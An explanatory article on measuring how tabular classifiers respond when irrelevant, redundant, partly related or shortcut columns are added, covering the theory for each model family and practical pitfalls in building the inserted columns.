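# How Added Irrelevant or Spurious Columns Affect Tabular Classifiers, and How to Measure It

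## What a column-insertion sweep measures

A column-insertion sweep tests how a tabular classifier responds to columns that should not help it make predictions. The experimenter adds these columns to a table a few at a time and records at each step how well the classifier performs and which of its individual predictions have changed. If the classifier does not use the added columns, its performance stays flat. For many classifiers performance falls, and the sweep measures how far it falls and after how many added columns.

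### Tables, labels and scores

In a table of heart patients, each row is one patient and each column holds one kind of measurement, such as age, weight or blood pressure. Papers also call these columns features, attributes or variables. One further column, the label, holds what someone wants to predict. In an example from *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997), the label records whether a physician found heart disease.

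A classifier is a rule that predicts a class, here "disease" or "no disease", from the values in a row. A learning algorithm builds the rule from training data, which are rows labeled with their class. The experimenter then scores the rule on test data, which are rows not used to build it, because a rule can fit its training rows perfectly and still misclassify new patients.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test rows that the classifier gets right. Accuracy misleads when one class is much larger than the other. If 88% of a bank's customers decline an offer, a classifier that always predicts "decline" is 88% accurate but never identifies a customer who accepts. Many papers therefore report the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a classifier gives two sick patients risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy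 patients 0.6 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some papers multiply the AUC by 100 and write these values as 75 and 50.

Shots are the labelled examples that a classifier learns from. In an eight-shot experiment on a table of patients, it learns from eight labelled patients, however many the full table holds. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*, drew 4, 8 or 16 labelled rows at random from each of their tables. Scores can vary a lot depending on which rows are drawn. At four shots on a diabetes table, a standard simple classifier averaged an AUC of 57 out of 100 over three draws, with a standard deviation of almost 19.

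### Where unhelpful columns come from

Published benchmarks tend to hide the effect of irrelevant columns, because their tables are often small and their columns have already been chosen with care. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) points out that working data scientists instead collect as many columns as they can and compute more from the ones they have.

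Models in daily use also accumulate columns they don't need. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) describes two ways this happens. Newer columns can make an older one superfluous without anyone noticing, or a team under deadline can test a batch of columns, find that the batch helps as a whole, and add all of it, including the columns that do nothing. The paper recommends regularly rerunning the model with each column left out in turn. It also warns that a new column can change how the model uses every other column, which is one reason to record individual predictions in a sweep as well as the overall score.

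Some tables have far more columns than rows even before a sweep adds any. *Challenges of Big Data analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2013) uses a prostate cancer dataset with 148 samples and measurements for 12,719 genes.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, ranked the columns of their benchmark tables by importance and dropped the least important ones. Dropping up to half of the columns barely changed the accuracy of a strong classifier. A classifier trained only on the dropped columns did badly, so most of them were uninformative and not just repetitions of the ones that stayed. Cherepanova and colleagues observe that real tables seldom contain columns of pure random noise, which is consistent with this result because a column can contribute almost nothing without being random. A sweep with purely random columns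 is therefore cleaner and more artificial than the situation most practitioners face.

### The classifiers under comparison

Sweeps give quite different curves for different kinds of classifier.

- Nearest-neighbour classifiers find the training rows most similar to the new row and return the commonest label among them. They usually measure similarity over all the columns at once, so an added column enters the calculation whether or not it means anything.
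- Logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training is the search for the weights that best fit the labelled rows.
- Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each of which is a series of questions such as "is the patient over 60?". A random forest builds its trees separately and pools their answers, while boosting programs such as XGBoost build them one after another, each new tree correcting the errors of those before it.
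- Neural networks pass the row through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. The plain form is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP; the FT-Transformer adapts to tables the transformer architecture on which language models run.
- Tabular foundation models have already gone through training on many tables, often synthetic ones, before they meet the table in question. TabPFN, for instance, takes the labelled rows and the test rows together as input and returns predictions with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

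Language models need each row as text, such as "Age is 54. Blood pressure is 130." People use them in three ways. They can put a few labelled rows into the prompt and ask for the label of a new one, which is again in-context learning. They can fine-tune the model by adjusting some of its weights on the labelled rows, as TabLLM does. Or they can have the model write rules and let a smaller model make the predictions. In FeatLLM, by Han and colleagues, the language model gets a description of the task and a few labelled rows and writes ten conditions for each class. Program code checks every row against the conditions, and a small linear model learns a weight for each condition. FeatLLM repeats this 20 times and averages the results.

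### The sweep, step by step

Let X be the original table with d columns, y the labels, and A the learning algorithm under test.

1. Train A on the training rows of X and score it on the test rows. Call the score P(0).
2. Make m new columns, with a value for every row, training and test alike.
3. Train A again from scratch on the training rows of the widened table, and score it on the test rows of the widened table. Call this score P(m).
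4. Repeat with larger m, keeping the split between training and test rows fixed. Plot P(m) and the change P(m) − P(0).

For a model that learns in context, "train" in steps 1 and 3 means supplying the labelled rows as input. The test rows receive the same added columns as the training rows, filled in by the same procedure but with different values. P(m) depends on which columns were drawn, so one run gives one sample from its distribution.

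The horizontal axis varies between papers. Cherepanova and colleagues plot performance against the percentage of columns that are uninformative. At 50% there are as many inserted columns as original ones, and at 75% there are three times as many, so equal steps along this axis add very different numbers of columns.

Kohavi and John's reference point is the Bayes rule, a classifier that knows the exact probability of each class for every possible row and always picks the most likely class. Extra columns can never lower its accuracy, because the widened table still contains everything the original did and the classifier can ignore the rest. So when irrelevant columns pull P(m) below P(0) by more than chance would explain, the cause is how the algorithm learns from a limited number of rows, not a loss of information.

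Kohavi and John also give an example that amounts to a two-point sweep. Monk1 is an artificial problem with six columns, three of which are relevant to the label. The decision-tree program C4.5 had an error rate of 11.1% with only those three columns and 24.3% with all six. Five of the 15 splits in the six-column tree used irrelevant columns. In the notation above, P(0) is 88.9% accuracy, P(3) is 75.7%, and the change is −13.2 percentage points.

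### How a column can relate to the label

Columns that should not help come in several kinds, and a curve is hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows which kinds were added. The heart table can illustrate four.

| Kind of column | Example | Link to the label in training | Link to the label at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A random number for each patient | None, except by chance | None |
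| Redundant | Body-mass index, when height and weight are already there | Real, but nothing new | The same |
| Partly related | An unreliable home reading of blood pressure | Real but weak | The same |
| Shortcut | A code for the clinic, when most of the sick patients in training came from one clinic | Strong | Gone |

A column can have no association with the label on its own and still matter a great deal for predicting it. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when a patient has one of two genetic markers but not both, and each marker is present in half the patients, independently of the other. Knowing one marker doesn't help a doctor predict the disease, but knowing both settles the diagnosis. Kohavi and John's definition accounts for such cases by counting a column as irrelevant only if adding it to any subset of the other columns, including the empty one, leaves the class probabilities unchanged.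 Checking this on real data is laborious because, as *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) explains, it requires going through every subset, and a table with 11 original columns has 2,048 of them. In a sweep, the experimenter can skip the check by filling the added column at random, without reference to anything in the table, which makes it irrelevant by construction.

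Kohavi and John divide relevant columns into two grades. A column is strongly relevant if removing it would lower the Bayes rule's accuracy. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone would not lower accuracy, but removing it when certain other columns were also absent would. Redundant columns are weakly relevant, and they make the columns they duplicate weakly relevant too. In an example from *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, neither of two interchangeable columns is strongly relevant. Inserting a copy of "age" therefore changes the grade of the original "age" column, which inserting an irrelevant column would never do.

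The result of a sweep depends on the kind of column added. According to Kohavi and John, Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats columns as unrelated within each class, loses accuracy slowly as irrelevant columns accumulate but may lose it quickly when the new columns correlate with old ones. Redundant columns can also help. Cherepanova and colleagues insert products of original columns in part of their benchmark, and they note that data scientists compute such columns on purpose because they can be useful. Accuracy could therefore rise as these columns are added.

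A column that is partly related to the label can make a classifier less accurate, even though it carries real signal. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) describes a table in which four columns determine the label exactly and another matches it 75% of the time. Decision-tree programs put the 75% column at the top of the tree because it looked most predictive on its own, which made the trees less accurate than they would have been without it.

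The best-known examples of shortcuts come from images. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a pneumonia-detection model that relied on a metal token that technicians place at the corner of a chest X-ray. Hospitals positioned the token slightly differently, so its position helped predict how common pneumonia was in each hospital's scans. The clinic code in the heart table is the tabular equivalent.

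### Two meanings of "spurious"

Papers about sweeps often say that they test for "spurious correlations", and the phrase has two meanings that call for different experiments.

In the older statistical literature on wide tables, "spurious" often describes a correlation that exists only by chance in the finite training sample. Fan and colleagues simulated tables with 60 rows and either 800 or 6,400 mutually independent columns, and looked for the column that correlated most strongly with the first. Although every true correlation was zero, the strongest sample correlation was larger in the wider tables. With 6,400 columns, they could pick four whose combination was practically indistinguishable from the first column.

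Very small samples need far fewer columns for this. A yes/no column generated by coin flips has a 1 in 128 chance of matching eight labels perfectly or being their exact reverse. With 20 such columns, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. An identity number is an extreme case. John and colleagues remark that a patient's social security number is enough to identify the correct label for everyone in the training table, but is useless for anyone else.

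In machine learning, "spurious" more often refers to an association that is real in the training data but fails where the model is used, as a shortcut column's does. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that 126 (44%) considered whether a correlation generalises to unseen data, and 104 whether it is relevant to the task. Only 12 used a causal definition, although statistics textbooks define the term that way. Chance correlations also fail on unseen data, so a definition based on generalisation does not distinguish them from shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, also groups them together by counting a relationship as spurious if it is either coincidental or the product of some outside variable.

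There are two ways to tell a chance correlation from a shortcut. One is to collect more training rows from the same source, which weakens a chance correlation but strengthens the evidence for a shortcut. The other is to check held-out rows from that source. A chance correlation usually won't appear in them, but a shortcut will, because every row from that source shares it. Only data from another source, such as a different clinic, will reveal the shortcut.

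A sweep with irrelevant columns can therefore test only for chance correlations. This limit applies to the few-shot sweep of Han and colleagues, who attached columns from a census table to heart patients at random and described the result as the effect of adding spurious correlations. To test for shortcuts, the experimenter has to correlate a column with the label in the training rows and remove that correlation in the test rows.

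## How an irrelevant column can damage a classifier

An irrelevant column can match the labels by accident, make the distances between rows less informative, or lead a tree to split on it instead of a useful column. Many neural networks and linear models are also rotation invariant, so they need many rows to learn that a column is useless. The severity of all these problems depends heavily on the number of labelled rows.

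### Accidental matches

A column of coin flips matches all n labels, or reverses all of them, with probability 2/2ⁿ, or 1 in 128 for eight patients. With k such columns, the chance that at least one perfectly predicts the labels by chance is 1 − (1 − 2/2ⁿ)ᵏ. Each extra labelled row halves the probability for a single column.

| Labelled rows | 1 column | 20 columns | 100 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
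| 4 | 12.5% | 93% | almost certain |
| 8 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 54% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

An irrelevant column can fit the labels better than a useful one without matching them perfectly, because useful columns are seldom perfect either. Suppose one column agrees with the label for 75% of patients, and the experimenter adds 20 columns of coin flips. In a sample of eight patients, the best coin-flip column fits the labels more closely than the useful column about 60% of the time (counting a reversed match as a fit). The two tie in about 25% of samples, and the useful column fits better in the other 15%. An algorithm that kept the best-fitting column would usually keep an irrelevant one and score 50% on new patients instead of 75%.

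For numeric columns, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of the squared correlation between two independent normal variables. With n rows, it is Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2), which has a mean of 1/(n − 1). The same distribution also applies to yes/no labels if the column is normal. With 1,000 rows, a typical chance correlation is about 0.03, and the largest among 100 irrelevant columns is about 0.09. With eight rows and 20 irrelevant columns, the largest is typically about 0.74.

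A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the label, but an algorithm that weights every column can add up many such correlations, as Fan and colleagues found when they combined four. Least-squares regression on m irrelevant columns and n rows explains, on average, a share m/(n − 1) of the label's variance in the training data. With 100 columns and 1,000 rows, that is 10%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.32, and none of it carries over to new rows. The effect can be much larger in very wide tables. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) discusses a regression whose fitted values correlated 0.92 with the outcome, and warns that even that may not be noteworthy when there are very many columns to choose from.

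### Blurred distances

Irrelevant columns harm nearest-neighbour classifiers even if none of the columns happens to match the labels. Suppose a new patient is identical to a sick patient on the useful columns and at a squared distance of 4 from a healthy one. With only those columns, the classifier correctly picks the sick patient as the nearest neighbour.

Each added column of standard normal noise (mean 0, variance 1) increases the squared distance between any two patients by a random amount with mean 2 and variance 8. The mean does no harm because it increases all the squared distances equally, but the variance adds up. After m columns, the random part of a squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8m). With two columns that is 4, as large as the gap between the sick and the healthy patient. With 50 columns it is 20, five times the gap.

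The classifier makes an error when noise in the two distances puts the healthy patient nearer. This happens in 16% of cases with two irrelevant columns, 35% with 10 and 43% with 50, compared with 50% for guessing. The calculation assumes the columns are on a common scale. If the experimenter adds a column with ten times the spread, its contribution to the squared distance varies a hundred times as much, so the results of a nearest-neighbour sweep with unscaled columns may mostly reflect the columns' units.

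Irrelevant columns also harm support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, points out that these columns leave the margin unchanged but increase the distance between the two rows farthest apart. Performance on new data depends on the ratio of the margin to that distance, so adding irrelevant columns makes performance worse.

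### Wasted splits in trees

A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time. At each step, the standard procedure, CART, tries every cut point in every column and keeps the split that most reduces the variance of the label within the resulting groups. If half of 100 patients are sick, the variance is 0.25. A useful column might divide them into two groups of 50, one 80% sick and the other 20% sick. The variance within each group is then 0.16, a reduction of 0.09.

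Klusowski (2021), in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions*, derives a formula for this gain. For a yes/no column, the gain equals the label's variance times the squared correlation between the column and the label. The useful column has a correlation of 0.6. The best of 100 coin-flip columns would typically reach about 0.27, for a gain of 0.018. The tree therefore picks the useful column easily, and the other 100 have no effect on that split.

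Further down the tree, the groups get smaller and the protection weakens. An irrelevant column is as likely to fit the labels by chance in a branch with eight patients as it is in an eight-shot classifier. Numeric columns are more likely than yes/no columns to fit by chance because each has many possible cut points. This is probably part of why C4.5 used five of its 15 splits on irrelevant columns in Kohavi and John's Monk1 example.

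In theory, decision trees can tolerate many irrelevant columns. Klusowski proves that CART's error approaches the minimum as rows accumulate, even if the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of rows. The result requires the outcome to be a sum of separate effects, one per column, with a limit on their total size. It doesn't cover, for example, a disease that occurs when a patient has exactly one of two genetic markers. Neither marker reduces the variance on its own, so a greedy tree can't distinguish the markers from noise columns at the first split. Ferreira (2019) gives examples in which random forests may converge extremely slowly or never reach the best predictor, and finds that forcing the first splits to use variables the default forest neglects often helps a great deal. His evidence is mostly intuitive argument and numerical experiment.

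In a random forest, irrelevant columns also reduce the chance that a useful column is available at each split. The algorithm usually limits each split to a random subset of the columns so that the trees differ, and for classification the usual subset size is the square root of the number of columns. Suppose two columns are useful. With 10 columns and three tried per split, the subset includes at least one useful column 53% of the time. With 100 columns and 10 tried, this drops to 19%, and with 1,000 columns and 31 tried, to 6%. Trying a third of the columns instead would keep the probability near 55% however many columns there are, but would take more computation.

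When the subset contains no useful columns, the tree splits on noise. This split adds no information about the label but divides the rows between two branches, leaving less data for later splits. If a useful column is available at 19% of splits, a tree makes about four useless splits, on average, before it can use one. If each useless split halves the data, 1,000 rows shrink to about 60 per branch. Averaging over the forest recovers some of the loss because different trees split on different irrelevant columns.

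The theory supporting the claim that random forests are immune to irrelevant columns may not apply to small tables. Biau (2010), in *Analysis of a Random Forests Model*, proves for a close relative of the original algorithm that the speed of convergence depends on the number of useful columns and not on the number of irrelevant ones. But *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) notes that results of this kind assume the forest succeeds in splitting on the useful columns, which it calls "a strong assumption". A forest that tries 10 columns out of 100 fails to split on a useful column at most of its splits. *Consistency of random forests* (2014) proves that forests eventually split mostly on useful columns when effects are additive, and Klusowski's results allow the share of columns tried to shrink towards zero. Both describe what happens as the number of rows grows without limit, so they are a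 weak guide to a table with a few hundred rows.

### Rotation invariance

Plot a table with two columns, height and weight, as points on a sheet of paper. Turning the sheet by 45° gives each patient two new coordinates, one proportional to height plus weight and the other to weight minus height. The points keep their positions relative to one another. Ng calls an algorithm rotation-invariant if rotating the training and test rows in the same way never changes its predictions. (For an algorithm with random elements, the distribution of predictions has to stay the same.)

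Many algorithms meet this definition. Nearest-neighbour classification with Euclidean distance is invariant because rotation preserves distance. Ng's list also includes plain logistic regression, support vector machines with most kernels, neural networks trained by backpropagation, and any algorithm that runs on principal components if the columns aren't rescaled first. Converting the data to principal components can therefore remove a decision tree's natural advantage. Decision trees with ordinary one-column splits are not invariant, nor are naive Bayes and most column-selection methods.

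Whether a neural network is rotationally invariant depends on its first layer. If every unit in that layer takes a weighted sum of all the columns, rotating the data rotates the trained weights, and the sums stay the same. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) adds the condition that the initial weights are zero or drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction.

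Such an algorithm needs as many rows to learn that only column 1 matters as it does to learn that an equal mixture of all 100 columns matters, because one problem is a rotation of the other. It can't take advantage of the fact that in most tables the columns are the natural units, and many of them individually contribute nothing. Grinsztajn and colleagues explain intuitively that the algorithm has to find the original orientation of the columns before it can drop the uninformative ones.

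In logistic regression, switching from L2 to L1 regularisation removes the property. Both discourage large weights by adding a penalty to the training objective. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. If one column has weight 1 and 99 others have weight 0, both penalties equal 1. Rotating this solution so that all 100 columns have weight 0.1 leaves the L2 penalty at 1 but raises the L1 penalty to 10. L1 regularisation therefore favours solutions that use few of the original columns, and in practice it sets many weights to exactly zero.

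Ng proves two results about how many training rows are needed, writing p here for the total number of columns:

- For any rotation-invariant algorithm and any target error ε below 1/8, there is a problem in which a single column determines the label by a simple threshold, yet the algorithm needs on the order of p/ε rows to reach that error reliably.
- If a small set of columns with moderate weights predicts the label well, L1-regularised logistic regression comes close to that performance with a number of rows that grows only as log p.

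Going from 10 columns to 1,000 multiplies p by 100 and log p by 3. The results leave out constant factors, so they show how the required number of rows grows but not how many rows a particular table needs.

The proof of the first result starts from earlier work showing that some straight boundary in p dimensions, combined with some distribution of rows, takes on the order of p/ε examples to learn. That problem can be rotated so that the boundary depends on column 1 alone. A rotation-invariant algorithm makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so the one-column problem is just as hard. But this worst-case result shows only that a difficult table exists. The other columns in that table may well be correlated with column 1, whereas columns of random noise would not be.

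Ng's experiments are closer to a column-insertion sweep. He generated normally distributed columns, made the label depend on one of them, and trained on 100 rows while raising the total number of columns to 1,000. With L2 regularisation, the error quickly approached 50%, but with L1 it stayed very low even at 1,000 columns. L1 also did clearly better in wide tables when three columns mattered, and when relevance decayed exponentially from each column to the next.

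### When rows outnumber columns

Those experiments had up to ten times as many columns as rows, and many sweeps never reach that ratio. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) notes that bounds like Ng's become uninformative once there are at least as many rows as columns. If the label is an exact copy of one column, ordinary linear regression finds that column once it has enough distinct rows, even though it is rotation-invariant. The paper proves that adding noise to the label brings back the disadvantage of rotation-invariant algorithms.

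*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to classification. A patient with a 70% risk of disease appears in the table as either sick or healthy, so the label is noisy even if every diagnosis is correct. If the table recorded the 70% instead, a rotation-invariant algorithm could recover the right weights exactly. In the paper's model, the columns are independent and normal, and s of them determine the probability of disease. With n rows and p columns, any rotation-invariant algorithm has an expected loss that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times (p − 1)/n, whereas a simple alternative reduces this excess to about s log p/n. Adding 90 irrelevant columns to a table of 10 multiplies p − 1 by 11 but log p by only 2.

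## Choosing the columns to insert

An experimenter can fill the new columns of a sweep in several ways. All of those below keep the original columns, except the random mixtures.

### Gaussian noise

Each inserted value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. *Table2Image* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) draws the training and test values separately, so any pattern a classifier finds in the training noise does not carry over to the test data. Nothing else about the table changes, so the sweep isolates the effect of extra columns that carry no signal.

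They set the number of new columns at 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the original number, rounded to a whole column. In a table with eight columns, those settings add zero, one, one and two columns, so a count is a better choice than a percentage for narrow tables.

Gaussian noise is an easy test. When Cherepanova and colleagues compared methods for ranking columns by usefulness, every method picked fewer random columns than noisy copies or products of the original columns. The noise may also look unlike the rest of the table. If the other columns are yes/no answers, part of the damage to a decision tree may come from the noise being numeric. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024), which looks for groups of rows where a model fails, adds categorical columns instead. It draws them from several distributions because different methods are sensitive to different types of irrelevant column.

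### Shuffled copies

One way to make an irrelevant column is to copy an original column and shuffle its values, separately for the training rows and the test rows. The copy keeps the original's spread, categories, rounding and missing values but loses its link to the label. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) added such columns in *TabPFN*, up to the number the table already had. If Gaussian noise columns lower the score and shuffled copies don't, the noise's scale or type probably caused the drop.

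In a small sample, shuffled columns still have some correlation with the label by chance. The sweep is meant to measure the effect of such correlations, so reshuffling until they disappear will make the curve artificially flat.

Assigning a shuffled column back to its table can also undo the shuffle. Pandas, a Python library for handling tables, realigns the values by row label, which produces an exact duplicate of the original. The copy's correlation with its source over the whole table should be near 0, and a correlation of 1 means the shuffle failed. Counting matching values is a poor check because if 95% of patients have "no" in a column, a properly shuffled copy still matches the original in about 90% of rows.

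### Borrowed columns from an unrelated table

An experimenter can take columns from a donor table by drawing as many of its rows at random as the original table has, then attaching the chosen columns in random order with their names. The values are realistic and independent of the label.

The main reason to borrow columns from another dataset is to test whether a classifier uses their names. Tree ensembles don't use names, so for them a borrowed column is just realistic noise. A language model may discount a column named "occupation" because it has little to do with a heart diagnosis. Han and colleagues tested whether this happens by adding columns from Adult, a census table for predicting income, to data on heart patients.

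Donor tables are often more related to the target table than they seem. Adult and the heart table both record age and sex. Borrowing Adult's "age" would give each patient a second, random age under a name that matters for heart disease. The same problem would arise with Bank, a table for predicting which customers will take out a term deposit. Bank and Adult both describe people's personal and economic circumstances, so Adult's column names could plausibly be relevant to Bank's task even though the borrowed values couldn't be.

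A prompt from *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data* (2025), written for another purpose, would work for checking whether a borrowed column's name is off-topic. The prompt contains descriptions of the task and the columns but no data rows, and a language model rates each column's importance from 0 to 1. For a table of cars, GPT-3.5 gave "safety" 0.6 and "doors" 0.1. If a borrowed column scores as high as the original ones, its name is not off-topic.

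### Relevant names over random values

The procedure is the same, but the donor table comes from the same field as the target table. Han and colleagues attached columns from Myocardial, a table of heart-attack patients, to the heart table at random. A column about chronic heart failure sounds like a strong predictor of heart disease, but here its values belong to other patients. This tests whether a classifier relies more on a column's name than on the evidence in its values.

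The score can fall even when the model reasons well. With eight labelled patients, medical knowledge is often a better guide than the data, and a doctor given the same table would probably be misled too. Relying on column names hurts a language model here, but it can also make the model useful when there are so few examples.

This curve is hard to compare directly with the one for unrelated columns because the two donor datasets differ in more than their column names. In Myocardial, 94 of the 111 columns are categorical, compared with 7 of the 14 in Adult. A cleaner design is to generate one set of random values and test it twice, first under relevant names and then under irrelevant ones. Any difference beyond run-to-run variation then comes from the names.

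### Redundant columns

Inserting nonlinear functions of the original columns, such as logarithms, squares or products, tests how a classifier performs when several columns carry the same signal.

Adding redundant columns normally also widens the table. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, avoid this by fixing the total at 512 columns, two of which are informative. Each redundant column they add replaces a random one, so as the number of redundant columns rises from 1 to 128, the number of random columns falls from 509 to 382. The reduction in noise could therefore offset harm from redundancy and leave performance flat. A table with 382 random columns and no redundant ones would separate the two effects.

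The effect of a column computed from existing ones depends on the function used. A logarithm keeps values in the same order, so a decision tree gets the same splits from log(age) as from an exact copy of age, but logistic regression can use log(age) to fit a curve that it couldn't fit with age alone. A product can make a difficult problem easy. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two genetic markers, each coded as −1 or 1. The product of the markers is −1 for every sick patient and 1 for every healthy one, so adding it as a column could raise accuracy sharply even though it contains no new information.

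A new column can depend on the original column even when their correlation is low. For example, a column whose values are symmetric around zero has zero correlation with its square, although the column determines the square.

Some transformations also add information about the label without the experimenter noticing, such as replacing each clinic's name with the share of its patients who are sick. Experimenters can check for this by deleting the labels from the file and rerunning the code that creates the columns. The code should still run and produce the same values.

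*TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models analyse tables, adds two to five redundant columns as decoys, such as rounded or ranked versions of an original column. It excludes constant columns and columns that contain the answer. For each decoy, it records the source column and the wrong answer that would result from misusing the decoy. A similar record in a sweep would help trace a changed prediction to a particular column.

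### Random linear mixtures

One way to widen a table without adding information is to replace its columns with weighted sums of them, using random coefficients. If height and weight are on a common scale, one new column might be 0.3 × height + 0.8 × weight and another −0.6 × height + 0.5 × weight. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, widened two-column tables to as many as 64 columns this way. Anyone who knows the coefficients can recover the original two columns.

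This holds only if there are at least as many mixtures as original columns. In a second experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki reduced real tables to anywhere from one mixture to as many mixtures as original columns. The narrowest tables had lost information as well as columns, so a classifier might do better on wider ones simply because they contain more information.

Mixing also rotates the data, which can hurt tree-based models even when the number of columns stays the same. When Hollmann and colleagues randomly rotated their tables, the score of LightGBM, a tree-boosting program, fell more than the scores of an MLP and TabPFN. The sweep should therefore start from a mixed table with the original number of columns, so that every point on the curve includes the effect of mixing.

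Unless the original columns are first put on a common scale, the one with the largest units will dominate every mixture. The range of the weights also affects how correlated the mixtures are. If a table has many independent columns, the correlation between two mixtures is about 0.75 when the weights are between 0 and 1, but averages about zero when they are between −1 and 1.

### Exact duplicates

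Copying the original columns under new names, with their values unchanged, lengthens the input without adding new data. These copies are a useful control for a language model that may do worse on long prompts.

For other classifiers, duplicates can change the balance between columns. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, a second copy of "age" doubles the effect of age on squared distances. In logistic regression with an L2 penalty, splitting a weight equally between two copies halves its penalty, so the model can rely more heavily on that column. Duplicating every column the same number of times preserves the balance in a nearest-neighbour classifier because all distances grow by the same factor. The classifier should then make the same predictions as before, apart from ties, which also provides a check on the code.

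### Partly related columns

A partly related column mixes signal with noise. Let u be a column that carries signal, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let e be standard normal noise. The new column is

z = s·u + √(1 − s²)·e

where s, between 0 and 1, sets the share of signal. The new column also has variance 1. If u has correlation c with the label, z has correlation s·c, so to get a chosen correlation r the experimenter sets s = r/c.

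Suppose blood pressure has a correlation of 0.5 with heart disease, and the experimenter wants a less reliable version with a correlation of 0.3. Then s = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and z = 0.6u + 0.8e. A patient whose blood pressure is one standard deviation above average (u = 1) and whose noise value is −0.5 (e = −0.5) gets z = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The new column cannot have a higher correlation with heart disease than blood pressure does, and it adds no information about the label beyond what blood pressure provides. Cherepanova and colleagues add noise to original columns in a similar way.

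Using the label itself as u is simpler and makes s equal to r, but each added column then adds new information about the label. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, one such column with a correlation of 0.3 has an AUC of 0.67. Twenty of them combined reach 0.98, so the curve will probably rise, and the sweep will no longer test columns that shouldn't help.

The experimenter can make a yes/no column by copying the label and reversing it in a fixed share of rows, chosen at random. A column that agrees with the label in 75% of rows has a correlation of 0.5 with it if the classes are the same size, but 0.35 if one class makes up 12% of the rows. Lee and colleagues build shortcut columns the same way, but give them random values in the test rows.

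All these correlations are for a large table. If a column is built to have a correlation of 0.3, its correlation in a sample of eight rows will vary by about 0.34 either way, so it is better to check it on the full table.

### Mistakes that change what the sweep tests

Joining two sorted files without shuffling them can leak the label into the added columns. Suppose a file of 100 patients lists the 45 healthy ones first, and a file of 100 census rows lists the 76 low earners first. Joining them row by row pairs all 24 high earners with sick patients. Income then has a correlation of 0.51 with heart disease, and any borrowed column linked to income, such as capital gains, helps predict the diagnosis. A random split into training and test rows keeps the leak in both sets, so the score may rise as columns are added.

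Shuffling the donor rows before joining the files prevents this, as long as the software doesn't realign them. To check, one can train a classifier on the inserted columns alone, using plenty of rows, and score it on test rows. The AUC should be close to 0.5. With 100 sick and 80 healthy test patients, an AUC between about 0.41 and 0.59 is consistent with chance.

Another decision is whether to shuffle several columns together or separately. Shuffling them together, by moving whole donor rows, preserves the correlations among the borrowed columns, such as the one between education and income. Shuffling them separately destroys these correlations and can produce impossible combinations, such as a female husband, that a language model might detect.

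Independent columns can be the harder test for some classifiers and correlated columns for others. With ten independent coin-flip columns, there is a 7.5% chance that at least one perfectly matches or reverses the labels of eight patients. If the ten columns are identical, the chance is 0.8%. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, identical columns are the harder test because they make distances noisier. Ten independent columns of standard normal noise add an amount with a standard deviation of about 9 to each squared distance, while for ten identical columns the standard deviation is about 28. Readers can check which kind of shuffle took place by comparing the correlations among the inserted columns with those in the donor table.

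Noise on the wrong scale can make a sweep meaningless, especially for nearest-neighbour classifiers. It helps to list the spread, number of distinct values, decimal places and share of missing values for the original and inserted columns side by side, before and after any rescaling. To study scale itself, an experiment can vary it as a separate setting. Lee and colleagues, for example, multiply their shortcut column by 0.5, 1 or 2.

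Finally, a real column that seems useless may be related to the label. For example, patient numbers might follow the order of admission, and a hospital might have admitted its most serious cases first. Testing the column on its own can miss a relationship that appears only in combination with other columns, as with the two genetic markers. A better check is to run the sweep with the column both unshuffled and shuffled, repeating each version several times. If the curves for the two versions differ by more than the repeats within each version do, the unshuffled column was probably related to the label or to the other columns.

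### Matching the columns to the question

| Question | Columns to insert | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Do extra columns without signal lower the score? | Gaussian noise, matched in scale and type | The original table |
| Does the harm depend on how artificial the noise looks? | Shuffled copies | The same number of Gaussian columns |
| Does the classifier discount columns that are off-topic? | Borrowed columns from an unrelated table, with their names | The same values under neutral names |
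| Does it trust a relevant name over the data? | Random values under names from a related field | The same values under irrelevant names |
| Does repeated signal cause harm? | Nonlinear transformations of original columns | A table with the same number of random columns and no redundant ones |
| Does a weak signal distract from a stronger one? | Noisy copies of an original column | The same number of shuffled copies |
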